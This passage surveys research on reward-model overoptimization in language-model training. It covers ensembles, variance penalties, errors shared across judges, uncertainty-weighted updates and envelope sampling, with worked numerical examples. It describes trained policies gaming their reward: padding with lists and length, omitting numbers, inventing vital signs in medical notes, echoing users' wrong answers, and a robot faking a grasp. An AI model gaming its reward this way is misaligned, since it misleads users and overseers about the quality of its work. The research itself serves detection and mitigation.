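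*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have worsened it.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons $M$ and the allowed divergence $K$. In their model, it grows roughly as

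$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The formula also implies that optimization, measured by $K$, should grow in step with $\log M$. For best-of-$n$, twice as many comparisons therefore justify choosing among about twice as many answers. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores for the smallest proxy. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so that test hardly distinguishes the two, but the square root fitted better for larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues didn't test human preferences or train policies with reinforcement learning.

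Experiments with a gold model treat its scores as the truth. If the gold model overweighted conspicuous events, staging them would count as real improvement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and mention the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. Their curves therefore measure how badly a proxy matches the gold model, not the gold model's own errors.

### Averages, worst cases and variance penalties

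Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a similar setup. They trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Write $R_i$ for the score from model $i$ and $k$ for the number of models. They combined the scores in three ways:

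$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_i R_i, \qquad \text{penalized} = \text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{variance}.$$

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized. Taking the mean alone doesn't penalize disagreement, so a policy can still gain by getting a large enough overestimate from one model.

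The gold model had 7 billion parameters and most of the proxies had 44 million. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and penalized scores showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 answers, but the mean showed some when labels were noisy.

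Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The worst-case and penalized scores reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also took a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. With noisy labels, the variance between the models grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting individual models. An ensemble of four or five models seemed to be enough.

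These are good results for errors that differ between models. But Coste and colleagues tested random label flips, which don't favour any particular kind of answer. They did not test labels from judges who share a bias.

### Five reward models and three answers

Suppose five reward models score three answers on a common scale. The honest answer is the best. The narrow exploit relies on a flaw in two of the models, and the shared trick relies on a conspicuous feature that all five overrate. The penalized score uses $\lambda = 0.5$.

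| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 6, 6, 5, 6, 6 | 5.8 | 5 | 5.72 |
| Narrow exploit | 10, 10, 4, 4, 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 2.08 |
| Shared trick | 8, 8, 7, 8, 8 | 7.8 | 7 | 7.72 |

Both bad answers have a higher mean score than the honest one. The worst-case and penalized scores put the narrow exploit below the honest answer but leave the shared trick above it. A weak penalty is enough for the narrow exploit, which falls below the honest answer at any $\lambda$ above about 0.07. No value of $\lambda$ works against the shared trick, because it scores exactly 2 points more than the honest answer in every model, so the two answers have the same variance and lose the same amount to the penalty.

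### Errors that every model shares

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found shared tricks of this kind in reward models trained on real human preferences. The researchers pretrained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each version five times. Some of their ensembles combined models with different pretraining, and others combined models that differed only in fine-tuning. Because the scores of separate models have no common zero, the researchers added a small training term that pulled the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

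The 25 models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

This diversity helped on a task of summarizing Reddit posts. Best-of-$n$ summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 90% for one that varied in pretraining. These win rates come from a bigger reward model trained on the same preferences. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those preferences, revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning, so an evaluator with the same training data as the ensemble may miss the ensemble's mistakes.

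The researchers then looked for large changes in what the trained policies wrote:

- On a helpfulness task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data contained lists. After training on the ensemble's mean, about 50% of the policy's answers did.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The longest sequence that a summary shared with the original post also doubled.
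- When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The missing numbers are an example of neglect. A summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict its source, and none of the reward models penalized the lost information enough.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data. There, models with similar training can extend the same pattern and agree on the wrong score. The published comparisons of lists and length used the mean, so a variance penalty might have reduced some of the changes in those features. It would have had little effect on any feature that all the models overrated equally.

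### What agreement can and cannot guarantee

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why disagreement misses shared errors. Suppose each of $J$ judges gives an answer its true quality plus an error. The errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between judges. Then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),$$

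$$\text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

As the correlation rises, the mean becomes less reliable while the judges appear to agree more.

If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, choosing the best-scoring of $K$ answers overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error. With $\sigma = 1$ and 32 answers, this gives:

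| Judges | Correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Limit on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.86 |

Five independent judges give a stronger guarantee than any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The guarantee covers a search among a fixed number of answers. It extends to a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the judges remain as reliable throughout the search as they were at the start, and policy training can easily make them less reliable.

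Nobody can find the shared error from the scores alone. If an answer's true quality were 2 points lower and every judge's error 2 points higher, the scores would be the same. In the five-model example, scores of 8, 8, 7, 8 and 8 could come from an excellent answer or from an ordinary one that uses a trick the models overrate. Telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as a test of whether the answer is correct.

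Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using five judges to choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics test problems. The plain mean picked a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems. The other rules, including the worst case and an uncertainty penalty, ranged from 7.5% to 10.8%, and none differed reliably from the mean. Using five judges instead of one raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The small model that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time, so the test could not easily reveal differences.

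In another of their audits, four judges provided about as much information as 1.5 independent judges would. That figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. Using two sources of truth with unrelated errors would solve this problem. The researchers tried this with exact answers and a second judge, but the guarantee they calculated from 80 pairs of solutions was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

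### Can caution backfire?

Uncertainty penalties make a policy more cautious during reinforcement learning. Developers can also make it cautious beforehand by keeping it close to a reference model while it learns from stored preferences. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that this can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three levels of caution, then trained each version on mathematics problems, using the mean of three reward models as the reward. They measured damage by how far, and for how long, the relative gain in this proxy reward exceeded the gain in accuracy. Damage rose from 31.1 at the lowest level of caution to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest.

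The evidence for the paradox is thin. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. The second-stage penalty also rose with the level of caution, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage, although a stronger penalty should normally reduce hacking. For most of the training, the measured gap was negative, meaning accuracy had gained more than the proxy. At the lowest level of caution, the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the formula divides by a starting accuracy close to zero.

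The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that caution makes a policy's answers less varied, leaving it fewer ways to genuinely improve. But entropy, a standard measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three levels of caution. Their own proof also implies that more caution increases entropy, the opposite of what they set out to show. The idea is worth a larger test, but these results don't justify weaker penalties.

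### Giving less weight to doubtful answers

Running several reward models takes a lot of compute, so some methods estimate uncertainty from one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) introduces AdvPO, which uses the reward model's internal features to do this. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) instead ask how easily a small change to the reward model would reverse a training update.

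They use a variant of GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above average. An answer's advantage $A_j$ is its score minus the group's average, so an error in its sign pushes the policy the wrong way. Most reward models compute the score as $w \cdot h_j + b$, where $h_j$ is a list of features of the answer and $w$ holds their weights. If $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list, the smallest change to $w$ that can flip the sign has size

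$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ controls the amount of caution. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, but one is 2 units from the group's average features and the other is 10 units away. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the closer answer keeps 60% of its advantage, while the more distant one gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely.

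The researchers measured how often a gold model preferred each policy's answers to reference answers written by people. These are three of their six settings:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Standard training | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Variance penalty, three models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
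| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO had the best result in five of the six settings. In the sixth, where Qwen 1.5B wrote summaries, a different method, which changes how the reward model is trained, did best with 78.3%. The ensemble used smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but it still did poorly on the Pythia task with larger ones. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using the gold model's scores, which developers normally lack. With a very small KL penalty, the gold score collapsed even under SignCert-PO.

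The formula for $\Delta_j$ also shows which errors the method will miss. Since $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$, $\Delta_j$ equals the length of $w$ times the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $h_j - \bar h$. An answer therefore counts as most reliable when it differs from the others in exactly the direction the reward model favours. If the model has learned to favour lists, an answer that stands out mainly for its list may keep nearly all of its advantage.

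Another way to save computation is to merge diverse parts into one reward model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a model with eight specialised components in each layer, then averaged the components' weights. With TinyLlama as the base model, policies trained on the merged model generally got higher gold scores than those trained on four-model ensembles, but their scores still peaked and then fell. The gold model was trained on the same preferences as the proxies, so it could share their biases.

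### Choosing which answers people check

The outside evidence that Afrin and Shihab call for is expensive, so it matters which answers experts check. Developers often have experts label typical answers from the current model. But the answers that a judge overrates may be rare at first and become common only during training.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, which looks for such answers in advance. Developers sample from the policy they would get by optimizing against the uncorrected judge, giving extra weight to that policy's less probable answers, and send the samples to experts. The developers then correct the judge before training the policy they intend to use.

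The researchers tested this on notes of medical appointments. The judge rewarded complete documentation, so it overrated notes that invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. GPT-5.6 models stood in for physicians and rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes:

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
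| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both trained policies scored higher for completeness, so that score alone would not have revealed the invented vital signs. At a rate of 1.6%, a sample of eight typical notes would include at least one with invented vital signs only about 12% of the time.

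In a second test, the user suggested a wrong answer to each trivia question and the judge rewarded agreement. Optimizing against the uncorrected judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels from envelope sampling brought it down to 2.1%. The test allowed only two answers per question and calculated the effect of training exactly, so real training may benefit less.

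Unlike an ensemble, envelope sampling can correct an error that every learned judge shares, because it brings in new information. It still depends on experts who can recognise the error; in the appointment notes, someone has to compare the vital signs with the transcript. Dandapanthula and colleagues also assume that the original judge is roughly right, which may not hold if that judge cannot see an important part of the work.

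### Diversity that would expose a salience error

Disagreement among reward models can reveal a salience error when only some of them have learned it. This is most likely when labels are few or don't settle how much a feature matters. In Eisenstein and colleagues' data, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. When the researchers trained a separate policy on each of the five reward models, only three of the policies came to use lists in about 50% of their answers. But if raters consistently favour striking moments, more labels will make the models disagree less, and the variance penalty will shrink.

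Variety in the training data is useful only if it comes from differences in how people judge. Five models trained on whole-clip comparisons would probably all learn any peak-end bias in those comparisons. If some raters scored short segments instead, a model trained on their ratings might give steady work more reward. Pairs of answers with the same content but different lengths or layouts could similarly separate the effect of content from that of length or layout.

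When some of the work is hidden from the camera, the judges need different views. A second camera would probably have exposed the 2017 robot's fake grasp. Using different judges with the same view is less dependable. For example, the scores from Robometer and RoboReward both depended little on which drawer the instruction named, and re-rendering the input images fixed this for Robometer.

A better-informed judge helps only if the rule for combining scores gives its low score enough weight. Suppose a judge with a second camera replaces the fifth model in the example and gives the shared trick 2 points and the honest answer 6. The trick's mean is now 6.6, still above the honest answer's 5.8. But its worst-case score falls to 2 and its penalized score to 3.88, so the honest answer now ranks higher under both of those rules.

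But if the second camera's view is blocked and the judge gives both answers 2 points, their worst-case scores are tied, and the honest answer's penalized score falls to 3.80, slightly below the trick's. Developers should therefore test a judge on real and staged successes whose outcomes they already know before adding it to the ensemble.
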